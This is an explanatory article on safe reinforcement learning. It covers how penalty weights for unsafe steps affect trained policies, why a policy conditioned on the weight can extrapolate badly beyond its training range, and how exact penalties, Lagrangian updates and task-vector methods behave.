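# Safety penalties that take a learned policy outside its training range

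## Safety penalties and policies that take instructions as input

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A safety penalty is an amount subtracted from that reward for every unsafe step, and a common way to make an agent safer is to increase the penalty. Within limits, this works while the agent is still learning. But some agents finish training before anyone sets the penalty, and then receive it as part of the input to a neural network. A large penalty can make that input unlike any in the training data, and the agent may not behave more safely as a result.

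### A robot and a wet floor

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a tiled floor to reach its charging point. The direct route takes four moves and crosses two wet tiles, where the robot may slip. The route around the puddle takes eight moves, all on dry tiles. The robot's position is the state, and a move to a neighbouring tile is an action. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the charging point adds 10. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode, which is 6 for the direct route and 2 for the route around the puddle.

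A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. Here the rule is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the expected return. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy. The value is 9 one move before the charging point, and 2 at the start for a robot that goes round the puddle. Many algorithms train a second network to estimate these values and shift the policy towards actions with high estimates. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

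The reward so far doesn't account for water, so training produces a robot that drives through the puddle. The first step in fixing this is to add a second number, the cost, which measures how unsafe each step was. It is 1 for a wet tile and 0 for a dry one. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that cost should be kept separate from reward because a single score mixes up how well the agent does its task with how safely it does it. Cost adds up over an episode as reward does, and it has its own value function, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* by replacing reward with cost in the usual definition. On the straight route, the cost value at the start is 2.

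### The budget and the penalty

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with a cost function and a budget d, the total cost an episode may incur. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost. The constrained objective is then

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The penalised objective drops the budget and puts a price on cost instead:

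maximise R(π) − λC(π).

The factor λ is the penalty weight. Because return and cost are both sums over steps, the second objective is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. It remains in use because any standard algorithm can run on it. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the comparison agents lose λ from their reward whenever they leave the set of safe states, with λ set to 1 for one agent and 1000 for another. In *FAITH* (2026), the penalty grows with the size of the violation.

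For the robot the arithmetic is short.

| Route | Moves | Return | Cost | Penalised return at λ = 1 | Penalised return at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Round the puddle | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two routes tie at λ = 2. The best policy drives through the water when λ is lower and goes round it when λ is higher, so as λ rises, behaviour changes once, at 2, rather than gradually.

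The two objectives also require different decisions from the designer. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robots that must cross cluttered rooms, explains this with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer can fix the fine and accept the resulting collision rate, or fix the collision rate and let the algorithm adjust the fine, which is then called a Lagrange multiplier. Choosing the fine is difficult because, as Ray and colleagues point out, no rule that can be checked before training converts a safety requirement into the right weight. The value λ = 2 was easy to find above only because both routes were known in advance.

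Some budgets have no corresponding penalty weight. Suppose the robot's budget is 0.5. The best policy takes the straight line in one episode out of four, for an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected return of 3. No fixed λ singles out this mixture, because the best policy always takes the straight line when λ is below 2 and never takes it when λ is above 2, and every mixture scores the same when λ is exactly 2. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible outside them. A policy that chooses at random between its two available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that training will find it.

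The budget is a weak guarantee because it limits only the average cost per episode. In the mixture, one episode in four still has a cost of 2, four times the budget. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish limits on an episode's total cost, which suit quantities such as energy consumption, from limits on every step, which they consider indispensable for avoiding accidents.

### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

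Researchers use the term "reward shaping" for two practices with opposite aims. In the strict sense, shaping is a training aid. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as training on R + F but judging performance on R alone, where R is the task's own reward and F is the aid. F should help the agent find a good policy sooner without changing which policy is best. A carelessly chosen F can fail badly. Bahrpeyma recalls a 1998 experiment in which a bicycle-riding agent earned extra reward for progress and learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly without reaching its goal.

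Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of F that rules this out. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and let a step from s to s′ add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode the intermediate potentials cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes out the result: after T steps the shaped return equals the original return plus γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The policy has no influence on the starting state s_0. If the episode runs on without end, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the other term shrinks to nothing. Every policy's expected return then shifts by the same constant, and their ranking stays as it was. The result needs an infinite horizon or, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) adds, an absorbing state, a final state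 that the agent never leaves. In an episode that a clock cuts short, the leftover potential depends on where the agent happens to stand.

For the robot, let γ be 1 and let the potential be minus the number of moves to the charging point, counted straight across the tiles. A move nearer then adds 1 and a move away subtracts 1. The straight line gains 4. The way round loses 2 at first but also gains 4 overall. The returns become 10 and 6, so the straight line's return is still 4 higher. A safety penalty instead subtracts 2λ from the straight line's return and nothing from the other route's, so a large enough λ reverses their order.

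A safety penalty is meant to change which policy is optimal, so someone about to raise one cannot rely on the policy-invariance theorem of Ng and colleagues. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars and deducted reward whenever its tip came within 8 cm of one. Hao states that the policy-invariance guarantee does not apply to this penalty, which changes the optimal policy by construction. The arm kept a minimum clearance of 47.9 mm, compared with 9.6 mm without the penalty, and took a path about 19% longer. The name "reward shaping" is used both for changes that preserve the optimal policy and for changes that do not. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses it for a proximity penalty much like Hao's, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*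 (2025) notes in a footnote that the literature sometimes applies it to any change of reward.

### One network for many settings

A policy trained with λ = 3 is fitted to that value, so an operator who later wants more caution has to train again, and must do so for each further change. A conditioned policy avoids this retraining. Its network receives both the state and an input x that specifies the task, trade-off or budget, so the policy becomes π(a | s, x). During training, x varies together with the reward or budget it represents, and a single set of parameters learns a family of policies. After training, the policy is fixed, meaning that its parameters no longer update, but the operator can change its behaviour immediately by changing x.

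The extra input takes several forms. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the multiplier, λ. During training, they sample states and values of λ and compute the reward with the sampled λ. The trained policy then runs while λ rises and falls. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an agent that adapts to a new task by reading its interaction history, without changing its parameters. They report that the same agent behaves more aggressively under a larger safety budget.

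Behaviour foundation models accept the widest range of instructions. According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they supply near-optimal policies for any given reward function with little or no additional computation. Their policies take as extra input a task vector z, a list of numbers computed from the reward function. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that training uses randomly sampled vectors in place of real tasks. Because the procedure doesn't limit λ, an operator could in principle write r − λc with any λ, even 1000, convert it to a vector and immediately have a policy for it.

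### The trained range

How well the resulting policy works depends on the trained range, the set of inputs that the training data covered well. An input outside this range is out of distribution, and the network has to extrapolate. Whether an input is in range depends on the combination of its values. Suppose the robot trained with λ between 0 and 5 and with puddles of one to six tiles, but high values of λ occurred only with small puddles. Then λ = 5 with a six-tile puddle is out of distribution, even though each value appeared in training.

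A network gives no assurance outside its training range because of how it represents functions. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so they compute functions made of straight pieces. Training data determine where the pieces join. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates this with small networks that fit the curve x² between −3 and 3. More data improve the placement of the joints inside that interval, but no data constrain the network beyond it, where the outermost piece continues in a straight line. A line that leaves the curve at x = 3 with the curve's slope of 6 reaches 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. More generally, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes linear outside the training range along any direction from the origin, so the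 network can match only functions that are almost linear there.

The policy's output does not indicate when an input is unfamiliar, because the network performs the same operation on every input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU classifiers almost always produce high-confidence predictions far from their training data. Their result concerns classifiers, but a policy that chooses among a few discrete actions commonly has the same form, with one score per action, so there is little reason to treat a confident choice as a sign that the input was familiar.

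An example with invented numbers shows what this could mean for the robot. Suppose that at λ = 5, the edge of its training range, the score for going round the puddle exceeds the score for going straight by 3, and that on the outermost piece this lead shrinks by 0.1 for each further unit of λ. Nobody would notice the problem at λ = 5, where the robot goes round nearly every time. At λ = 35 the scores are equal, and beyond that the robot prefers the puddle more strongly as the penalty rises. If the lead grew by 0.1 instead, the robot would keep going round at every higher λ. Training has only a weak effect on how the lead changes with λ, because the robot's choice is already almost certain. A policy may therefore still behave correctly out of distribution, but its training gives no assurance that it will.

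### When the problem arises

The claim applies only to policies that stay fixed, or learn from fixed data, while the penalty changes. Raising λ beyond the trained range does not guarantee that these policies will behave more safely, and it may make them less safe.

By contrast, an agent that still learns in its environment can adjust to a higher penalty weight λ. The higher weight changes its reward, and updates based on the results of its actions correct its mistakes. A severe enough penalty may still keep it from learning anything, but the policy is trained under the same weight it will be used with.

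A fixed policy gets no further training, so the penalty weight λ can affect it only through its input. Raising λ has no effect on the policy's behaviour unless part of that input depends on λ. If part does, the policy responds to λ as well as it learned to in training, and beyond the trained range its response is an extrapolation. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for policies that take a remaining budget as input. In earlier safe in-context agents, the budget influences behaviour only by conditioning a frozen policy, with no separate check of an action's predicted cost. The paper finds that these agents can balance reward and safety poorly when deployment differs from training.

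The claim also covers learning from a fixed dataset, for a related reason. The parameters do update, but the agent cannot try the cautious actions that a higher λ favours. Where the dataset lacks those actions, their estimated values are extrapolations too. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every leftward action from a dataset and trained a policy on the remainder to reach two goals. The standard method overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal, while a variant that keeps value estimates low for actions absent from the data reached both.

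Someone with a finished network and a robot that still gets its wheels wet too often will want to raise λ, because it is the only setting that takes no work to change. They need to know how high λ can go before the policy stops responding to the penalty as intended.

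## Choosing a penalty when the policy is trained afresh

Retraining the robot takes a lot of resources, but it makes the penalty weight λ easiest to interpret. The new agent trains with the same λ it will be used with, so bad behaviour usually comes from the penalty or the learning process, not from unfamiliar inputs.

### A penalty with a lower and an upper limit

Suppose an agent has three options. A risky route gives a reward of 10 and has a 10% chance of passing through an unsafe state, which has a cost of 1. A safe route gives a reward of 6 and has a 1% chance of passing through that state. Staying put gives no reward and carries no risk. The agent keeps a route's reward even if it passes through the unsafe state, so the expected penalised returns are 10 − 0.1λ, 6 − 0.01λ and 0.

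| λ | Risky route | Safe route | Staying put | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Risky route |
| 44.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 | Either route |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Safe route |
| 300 | −20 | 3 | 0 | Safe route |
| 600 | −50 | 0 | 0 | Safe route or staying put |
| 1000 | −90 | −4 | 0 | Staying put |

The safe route is best only for penalties between about 44 and 600. Above 600, the agent doesn't move. This is the correct solution to the problem the designer set, and it is completely safe, but it makes the agent useless.

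The robot on the wet floor had no such upper limit because its dry route had zero cost, so every λ above 2 made that route the better choice. Here the safe route still carries some risk, and the upper limit is the payment divided by that risk, 6/0.01. The limits are therefore sensitive to a small probability that the designer may know only roughly. If the true risk on the safe route is 2%, the useful range shrinks to between 50 and 300. At 5% it runs from 80 to 120, and from 6% upwards no penalty makes the safe route the single best choice.

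### ROSARL and the smallest sufficient penalty

Some designers care far more about avoiding the unsafe state than about completing the task. They need the smallest penalty at which the best policy is also the one least likely to reach that state. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023), short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning", derives this value, called the Minmax penalty, from two properties of the environment.

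The diameter is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all the policies they consider. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two policies, find the starting state where their chances of finishing safely differ most, and note the difference. Controllability is the smallest such difference over all pairs. It is 1 when actions have certain outcomes and falls towards 0 as chance takes over. If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be below

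min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability}.

The proof compares the most reward a less safe policy can gain with the least it can expect to lose through the penalty. The gain is at most (R_max − R_min) × diameter, the difference between getting the best and the worst reward on every step of the longest episode. From some starting state, the less safe policy is also more likely to enter unsafe states, by a probability of at least the controllability. If the penalty is larger than the formula's, the expected loss from those extra visits exceeds the largest possible gain, so the less safe policy can't be optimal.

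Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states in which every step gives a reward of −1. The unsafe state is one step from the start and the goal is two steps away. When moves always succeed, the controllability is 1, the diameter is 2 and rewards lie between −1 and 0, so the formula gives a penalty of −2. Direct reasoning gives the same value, because reaching the goal gives a total reward of −2 and the agent will end the episode in the unsafe state unless doing so gives a total below −2.

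If each of the two routes above counts as one step and rewards range from 0 to 10, the controllability is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09 and the formula gives a penalty of about 111. Yet 45 is enough when the routes' rewards are 10 and 6. The formula gives a larger number because it has to cover every task with rewards in that range, including one whose safe route has a reward of 0. The 2023 paper presents the formula as exact, meaning that any smaller penalty would make the optimal policy unsafe, but the two routes are a counterexample. In a later poster, *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) claim only that diameter and controllability bound the Minmax penalty, and that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

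The derivation assumes that unsafe states end the episode, that later rewards count as much as early ones, and that every policy under consideration eventually finishes. The last assumption rules out policies that wait forever. Nangue Tasse and colleagues justify it by supposing that the return of such a policy has no lower bound, as happens when every step has a negative reward and the episode has no time limit. No finite penalty can then make waiting better than finishing. But most simulators stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. If each step of waiting has a reward of -0.1 and the episode stops after 1,000 steps, the return from waiting is only -100, and a large enough penalty can make waiting the best option again.

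Computing diameter and controllability would require knowing how every policy behaves, so the practical algorithm instead tracks the lowest and highest state values the agent has estimated so far and uses the gap between them as the penalty. Where outcomes are partly random, each accident tends to lower the minimum, which makes the next penalty larger. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep this rule and point out that it adds no new setting to tune.

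Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with a lava tile, where one move in four was random. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, consistent with the theoretical lower limit, and large ones took longer to converge. The learned penalty gave a good balance between safety and speed of convergence. They then added the rule to a standard learning algorithm, TRPO, on a simulated robot whose episodes ended at any collision. Over ten runs, the robot failed far less often than under plain TRPO or two constrained methods with a budget of zero. It also earned lower returns, which they attribute to a reward that favours heading straight for the goal.

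### When a larger penalty does no harm

A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that such a weight exists when the budget is zero. In their setting the environment has no randomness, and a state is viable if some policy can avoid failure forever from there. From any other state failure is inevitable, and they assume it happens within T steps. Then, for every penalty above some finite p*, all optimal policies avoid failure and earn as much as any failure-free policy can.

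This result sets no upper limit on the penalty because the penalty lowers the value only of states that lead to failure. A policy that keeps to viable states never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same whether the penalty is 100 or 100,000. In the route example, staying put is the only option that never fails, so it is the best policy when the penalty is very large.

The size of p* depends heavily on the discount factor γ. An agent may make its fatal mistake T steps before the failure. At the time of the mistake, the future penalty is discounted by a factor of γ^T, so the formula for p* divides by γ^T. With T = 50, this makes the required penalty 194 times as large if γ = 0.9, but only 1.65 times as large if γ = 0.99. Massiani and colleagues warn that a short-sighted agent can need an extremely large penalty. A designer who finds that only huge values of λ work should therefore check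 the discount factor before raising λ again.

The proof doesn't extend to budgets above zero, for the reason that the puddle example showed earlier: the best policy may be a mixture, and no fixed price singles it out. Zhang and colleagues get round part of this difficulty by charging only for cost above a limit. For each action they estimate the expected future cost, Q_c, and subtract

κ · max{0, Q_c − δ},

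where δ is the limit and κ is a fixed weight. They show that this penalty is exact if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier that any state requires. Nobody can easily compute that maximum, so they set κ to 5 and report that it works well across their tasks. In critically dangerous states the required multiplier may grow without bound and cause numerical trouble, which a fixed κ avoids at the price of a less exact solution.

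In the route example, suppose the agent must commit to one option and the limit is a 2% chance of the unsafe state. The risky route is now worth 10 − 0.08κ, while the safe route is worth 6 at every κ because it is within the limit. Any κ above 50 makes the agent choose the safe route, and raising κ further never makes it stay at home. However, the designer has to set an achievable limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the penalty also applies to the safe route, and the agent stays at home once κ exceeds 1,200.

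### Adjusting the weight during training

If the designer knows the budget but not the price, the training algorithm can search for the price. After the k-th round of policy updates, it measures the expected cost C(π_k), compares it with the budget d and sets

λ_{k+1} = max{0, λ_k + η(C(π_k) − d)},

where η is a step size. Suppose λ starts at 1, η is 0.035 and the budget is 25. A measured cost of 60 raises λ to 2.225. If the cost then falls to 40, λ still rises, to 2.75. It stays there if the next cost is exactly 25, and starts to fall only after the cost has dropped below the budget.

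The multiplier λ is therefore highest just as the agent returns to the budget, and it keeps pushing the cost down. The agent becomes too cautious, λ slowly declines, and the cost rises over the budget again. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) says this lag can cause unsafe behaviour while λ is still small and excessive caution once λ is large. Its method adds a correction that applies immediately, and only while the agent is over budget. The correction is weaker where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, because a strong correction there would overshoot.

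An older remedy sets λ with a PID controller, a method from engineering. The controller uses a weighted sum of the current violation, the accumulated violations and the latest increase in cost. The simple update above uses only the accumulated violations. Because the PID rule also responds directly to the current violation, part of the penalty disappears as soon as the violation does.

In both methods, only the training algorithm uses the multiplier λ, and the policy never receives it as input. The trained network has adapted to the penalties used in its last updates, regardless of λ's earlier values. Designs that do give the policy λ as input behave differently when λ changes.

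### How much the choice matters in practice

The largest available test is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight simulated tasks. In four, a robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four, a walking or running robot must keep to a speed limit. On each task they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. They also trained agents with the simple update and with the PID rule at two budgets per task. In total, they did 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

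On six tasks, both return and cost fell steadily as λ rose. On the other two, return rose slightly over short ranges of λ, which Spoor and colleagues think may be an effect of smoothing noisy results. The λ that met a given cost budget differed widely between tasks. The amount of return lost by tightening the budget also varied widely, even within one task. In the circle-following task, tightening the budget from a high level reduced return only slightly until the budget reached about 20, and below that return dropped steeply.

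Four of their comparisons show how unreliable the outcome can be. The fixed multiplier in each row is the value their sweep indicated for that budget, and each cell gives average return, then average cost.

| Task and budget | Fixed λ | Simple update | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle, 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Point robot, goal, 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
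| Four-legged "ant", 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Four-legged "ant", 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

No method did best in every case, and none of the three met the budget of 25 on the goal task. The most striking result was for the ant with a fixed multiplier, whose cost was close to zero but whose return averaged −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697 across seeds. This suggests that some runs failed outright. These agents trained with the same multiplier λ from the start, so a change of λ after training cannot explain the result.

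The average cost can also be within the limit when individual runs exceed it. On a running task with a budget of 400, the fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter budget than they need, so that any single agent is more likely to comply.

The values of λ that Spoor and colleagues use don't carry over directly to a reward of r − λc. Each policy update follows a gradient, the direction of parameter change that most improves the objective. They rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, then give the cost gradient a weight of λ/(1 + λ) and the reward gradient a weight of 1/(1 + λ). The weights are equal at λ = 1, and cost has about 91% of the weight at λ = 10. Raising λ shifts the balance toward cost without making the update ever larger, so their sweep avoids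 one of the problems that a large raw penalty can cause.

The units of cost also matter. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of six tasks built on the video game Doom, covers cost scales from 0.1 to 2.0. Cost means damage from falls in one task, poisonous items in another and harm to bystanders in a third, so a scale that suits one task gives little guidance for the next. Tomilin and colleagues designed every task so that an agent can always avoid cost, but it can do so and still perform badly. In the task where a stationary agent fires rockets at distant enemies, for example, an agent that never fires avoids harming bystanders but also hits no targets.

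*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* tests penalties that are much further apart, 1 and 1000, on lane-keeping with a simple vehicle and flying a loop with a quadrotor. The paper's own method restricts the policy to actions from which a backup controller can still reach safety. It achieved 100% safety and outperformed every baseline, including both penalty agents, so even a thousandfold increase in the penalty was not enough to match enforcing safety directly. However, the two values are too far apart to show where between them the best penalty lies, and a weight of 1000 on these rewards can't be compared directly with λ = 10 in the study by Spoor and colleagues.

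### Failures that have nothing to do with unfamiliar inputs

A large penalty can ruin an agent's performance in several ways, even when the agent trains on exactly the inputs it will later encounter. The most obvious is timidity. In the route example with λ above 600, the agent stays put because doing so has the highest penalised return. More training or a bigger network would only make it stay put more reliably. The remedy is a lower penalty or a different objective.

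An agent can also stay put when it shouldn't, because it explored too little. Suppose it first decides whether to move and then picks a route, and that early in training it picks the route at random. Moving is then worth 8 − 0.055λ on average, which is negative once λ exceeds about 145. At λ = 300 the safe route is worth 3 and is the best option, but moving is worth −8.5 on average early in training. The agent may therefore learn to stay put before it discovers that the safe route is worth taking. Zhang and colleagues warn that excessive punishment can make an agent too conservative to explore. Massiani and colleagues give the same warning about very large penalties, although their theorem allows such penalties.

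Penalties at the upper end of the useful range make training noisy. At λ = 500 the safe route returns 1 on average, so the agent should take it, but a trip without an accident returns 6 and a trip with one returns −494. Suppose the agent judges the route by a batch of 100 trips. About 37% of such batches contain no accident and average 6, and another 37% contain one accident and average 1. The remaining 26% contain at least two accidents and average −4 or worse, which makes the safe route look worse than staying put. At λ = 50, a batch with two accidents still averages 5. Gradients are computed from batches like these, so a large penalty on a rare event makes the gradients vary widely from one update to the next.

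The same numbers are hard for the network that estimates values, because it has to represent returns from 10 down to −494 while the payments of the two routes differ by only 4. Training commonly minimises squared error, so a 5% error on an accident, about 25, adds far more to the loss than confusing the two payments. This mostly reduces errors in the size of the disaster, and the network may blur the smaller differences that decide between ordinary actions. Massiani and colleagues mention this kind of bad scaling, which numerical analysts call ill-conditioning, as a practical reason to choose the smallest penalty that is large enough. Rescaling the updates, as Spoor and colleagues do, limits the effect on the policy's gradient but doesn't make rare accidents easier to estimate.

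These failures can look just like those of a fixed policy given an unfamiliar input, since in both cases someone raised λ and the robot stopped moving or moved badly. Training a new agent at the same λ helps to tell them apart. If the new agent behaves well, the penalty was reasonable and the old policy responded badly to it. If the new agent freezes too, the penalty itself or the difficulty of learning under it is enough to explain the result. One run is too few, given how much results varied between seeds in the study by Spoor and colleagues. Each of their runs took about 23 processor core-hours, so ten seeds at a single λ would take about 230, and a conditioned policy was meant to avoid this extra computation.

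## Raising the penalty when the policy receives a task vector or a multiplier

A conditioned policy avoids those 230 core-hours of training, but how well it performs with a new λ depends on how λ enters its input. In a behaviour foundation model, λ changes the task vector z, whereas in some safe reinforcement learning methods the policy receives the multiplier λ directly.

### Forward-backward representations

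Forward-backward representations are one of the main ways to build a behaviour foundation model. The method learns where a policy goes separately from how much reward each place gives. A zero-shot method produces a policy for a new reward without further training, and forward-backward representations did best of those compared in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022).

The successor measure M^π(s, a, s′) describes where a policy goes. It is the expected number of later visits to state s′ when the agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows policy π, with later visits discounted by γ. Let γ be 1 for the delivery robot. On the direct route it visits two wet tiles, one dry tile and the charging point, once each. Multiplying these visits by the reward for arriving in each place gives −1 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 6, the return of the direct route. Multiplying the same visits by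 the cost of each place gives 2. In general,

Q(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′) r(s′),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all states s′. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) points out the benefit of this split: anyone who knows M^π can evaluate the policy π on any reward without more training.

However, M^π has an entry for every pair of states, and it belongs to a single policy, whereas a new reward usually calls for a new policy. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) solves both problems with a family of policies π_z, one for each vector z of d numbers, and two networks that each output d numbers. The forward network F(s, a, z) summarises where π_z goes after action a in state s. The backward network B(s′) summarises how an agent can get to s′. The dot product of their outputs,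 which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, approximates the successor measure:

M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data recorded in s′. Putting this into the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′) = F(s, a, z)·E[r(s′)B(s′)].

The last factor is the task vector of the reward r, z_r = E[r(s)B(s)]. It is an average over the training data, so a sample of states and their rewards is enough to estimate it.

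The policy π_z takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z)·z. When z equals z_r, this product is the policy's expected return for the reward r. The policy then picks the best action in every state given how it will behave afterwards, which makes it optimal. With exact F and B, the operator therefore gets the optimal policy for any reward by computing one average.

Training uses no rewards. Each update samples recorded moves and some task vectors, then adjusts F and B so that the visits predicted before a move match the state the agent reached plus the discounted visits predicted from there. F learns about z only from these sampled vectors. If actions are continuous, another network usually chooses them, and it also takes z as an input.

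### What a penalty does to the task vector

Write z_R for the task vector of the reward and z_C for the task vector of the cost. The vector for the penalised reward is

z = E[(R(s) − λC(s))B(s)] = E[R(s)B(s)] − λE[C(s)B(s)] = z_R − λz_C.

This step is arithmetic and works for any λ, so extrapolation can only begin when z enters F. The same formula holds for any method whose task vector is a linear function of the reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) counts forward-backward representations and the related successor features among these methods. The formula doesn't hold for functional reward encoding, which uses a neural network to turn sampled rewards into the task vector (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*). With that method, a large penalty may be unfamiliar to the encoding network before the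 policy receives anything.

Suppose d is 2, z_R is (1, 0) and z_C is (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1. The table shows how the penalised vector changes.

| λ | Task vector | Length | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0° |
| 1 | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.89 | −63° |
| 2 | (−0.2, −1.6) | 1.61 | −97° |
| 5 | (−2, −4) | 4.47 | −117° |
| 10 | (−5, −8) | 9.43 | −122° |
| 100 | (−59, −80) | 99.4 | −126° |
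| No limit | Direction of (−0.6, −0.8) | Grows without bound | −127° |

Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged, so (−5, −8) specifies the same behaviour as any shorter vector in the same direction. But F takes the whole vector as its input, and an unfamiliar length can put that input far outside the trained range. Ollivier shows that if training treats the reward in each state as independent random noise, the task vectors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. If both entries of z have a variance of 1, about 27% of training vectors are longer than the vector at λ = 2, and one in 22,000 is longer than the vector at λ = 5. At λ = 10 the figure is about one in twenty billion billion, so no training run would include a vector that long.

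Many implementations avoid this by training on vectors of one length. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual length as √d, while Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, use 1. The choice doesn't matter as long as the operator rescales the penalised vector to the length used in training. With length √2, the vector at λ = 10 becomes (−0.75, −1.20). An operator can also check how sensitive a network is to length by giving it the same vector at several lengths. The best policy doesn't depend on length, so any change in behaviour is a network error.

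Rescaling does not change the direction, which is still −122° at λ = 10. As λ rises from zero, the direction moves along an arc from z_R to −z_C. The far end is an instruction to avoid cost and ignore the task. The arc measures 180° minus the angle between z_R and z_C, so it is longest when reward and cost occur in the same places.

Once the vector has a fixed length, very large penalties are less extreme than they look. By λ = 2 the vector has already turned through 97 of the 127 degrees. Between λ = 10 and λ = 1,000 it turns by less than 5°. A policy that works well at 10 will probably therefore receive a similar input at 1,000, and an operator who wants to know how it handles enormous penalties can test it on −z_C directly. (As with any penalty weight, these values of λ depend on the units of cost.)

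An input similar to those used in training doesn't guarantee a useful policy. Under pure avoidance, the delivery robot has no reason to prefer the dry route to staying put, because neither is penalized. At λ = 1,000, the dry route is still better by 2 points, but rescaling z to length 1 divides all returns by about 1,000, which reduces the difference to 0.002. A tiny error in F could then stop the robot, even if the input is well inside the trained range.

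### Which directions training covers

Whether −z_C is unfamiliar depends on how the training procedure chose its vectors. Di Ventura and colleagues explain that random training rewards should cover the rewards the operator specifies later if they are diverse enough. According to Bendib and colleagues, most existing algorithms draw z uniformly from a sphere, so −z_C is as likely to come up as z_R. This leaves no gap at the end of the arc, and therefore no reason to expect a rescaled vector to be less familiar at a high λ than at a low one.

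In high dimensions, however, uniform samples are sparse. If d is 50, about two-thirds of the training vectors are at an angle between 82° and 98° to −z_C, and practically none are within 10° of it. But the same is true of z_R and every other task vector, so the network always has to generalise from distant examples, including on tasks where it does well.

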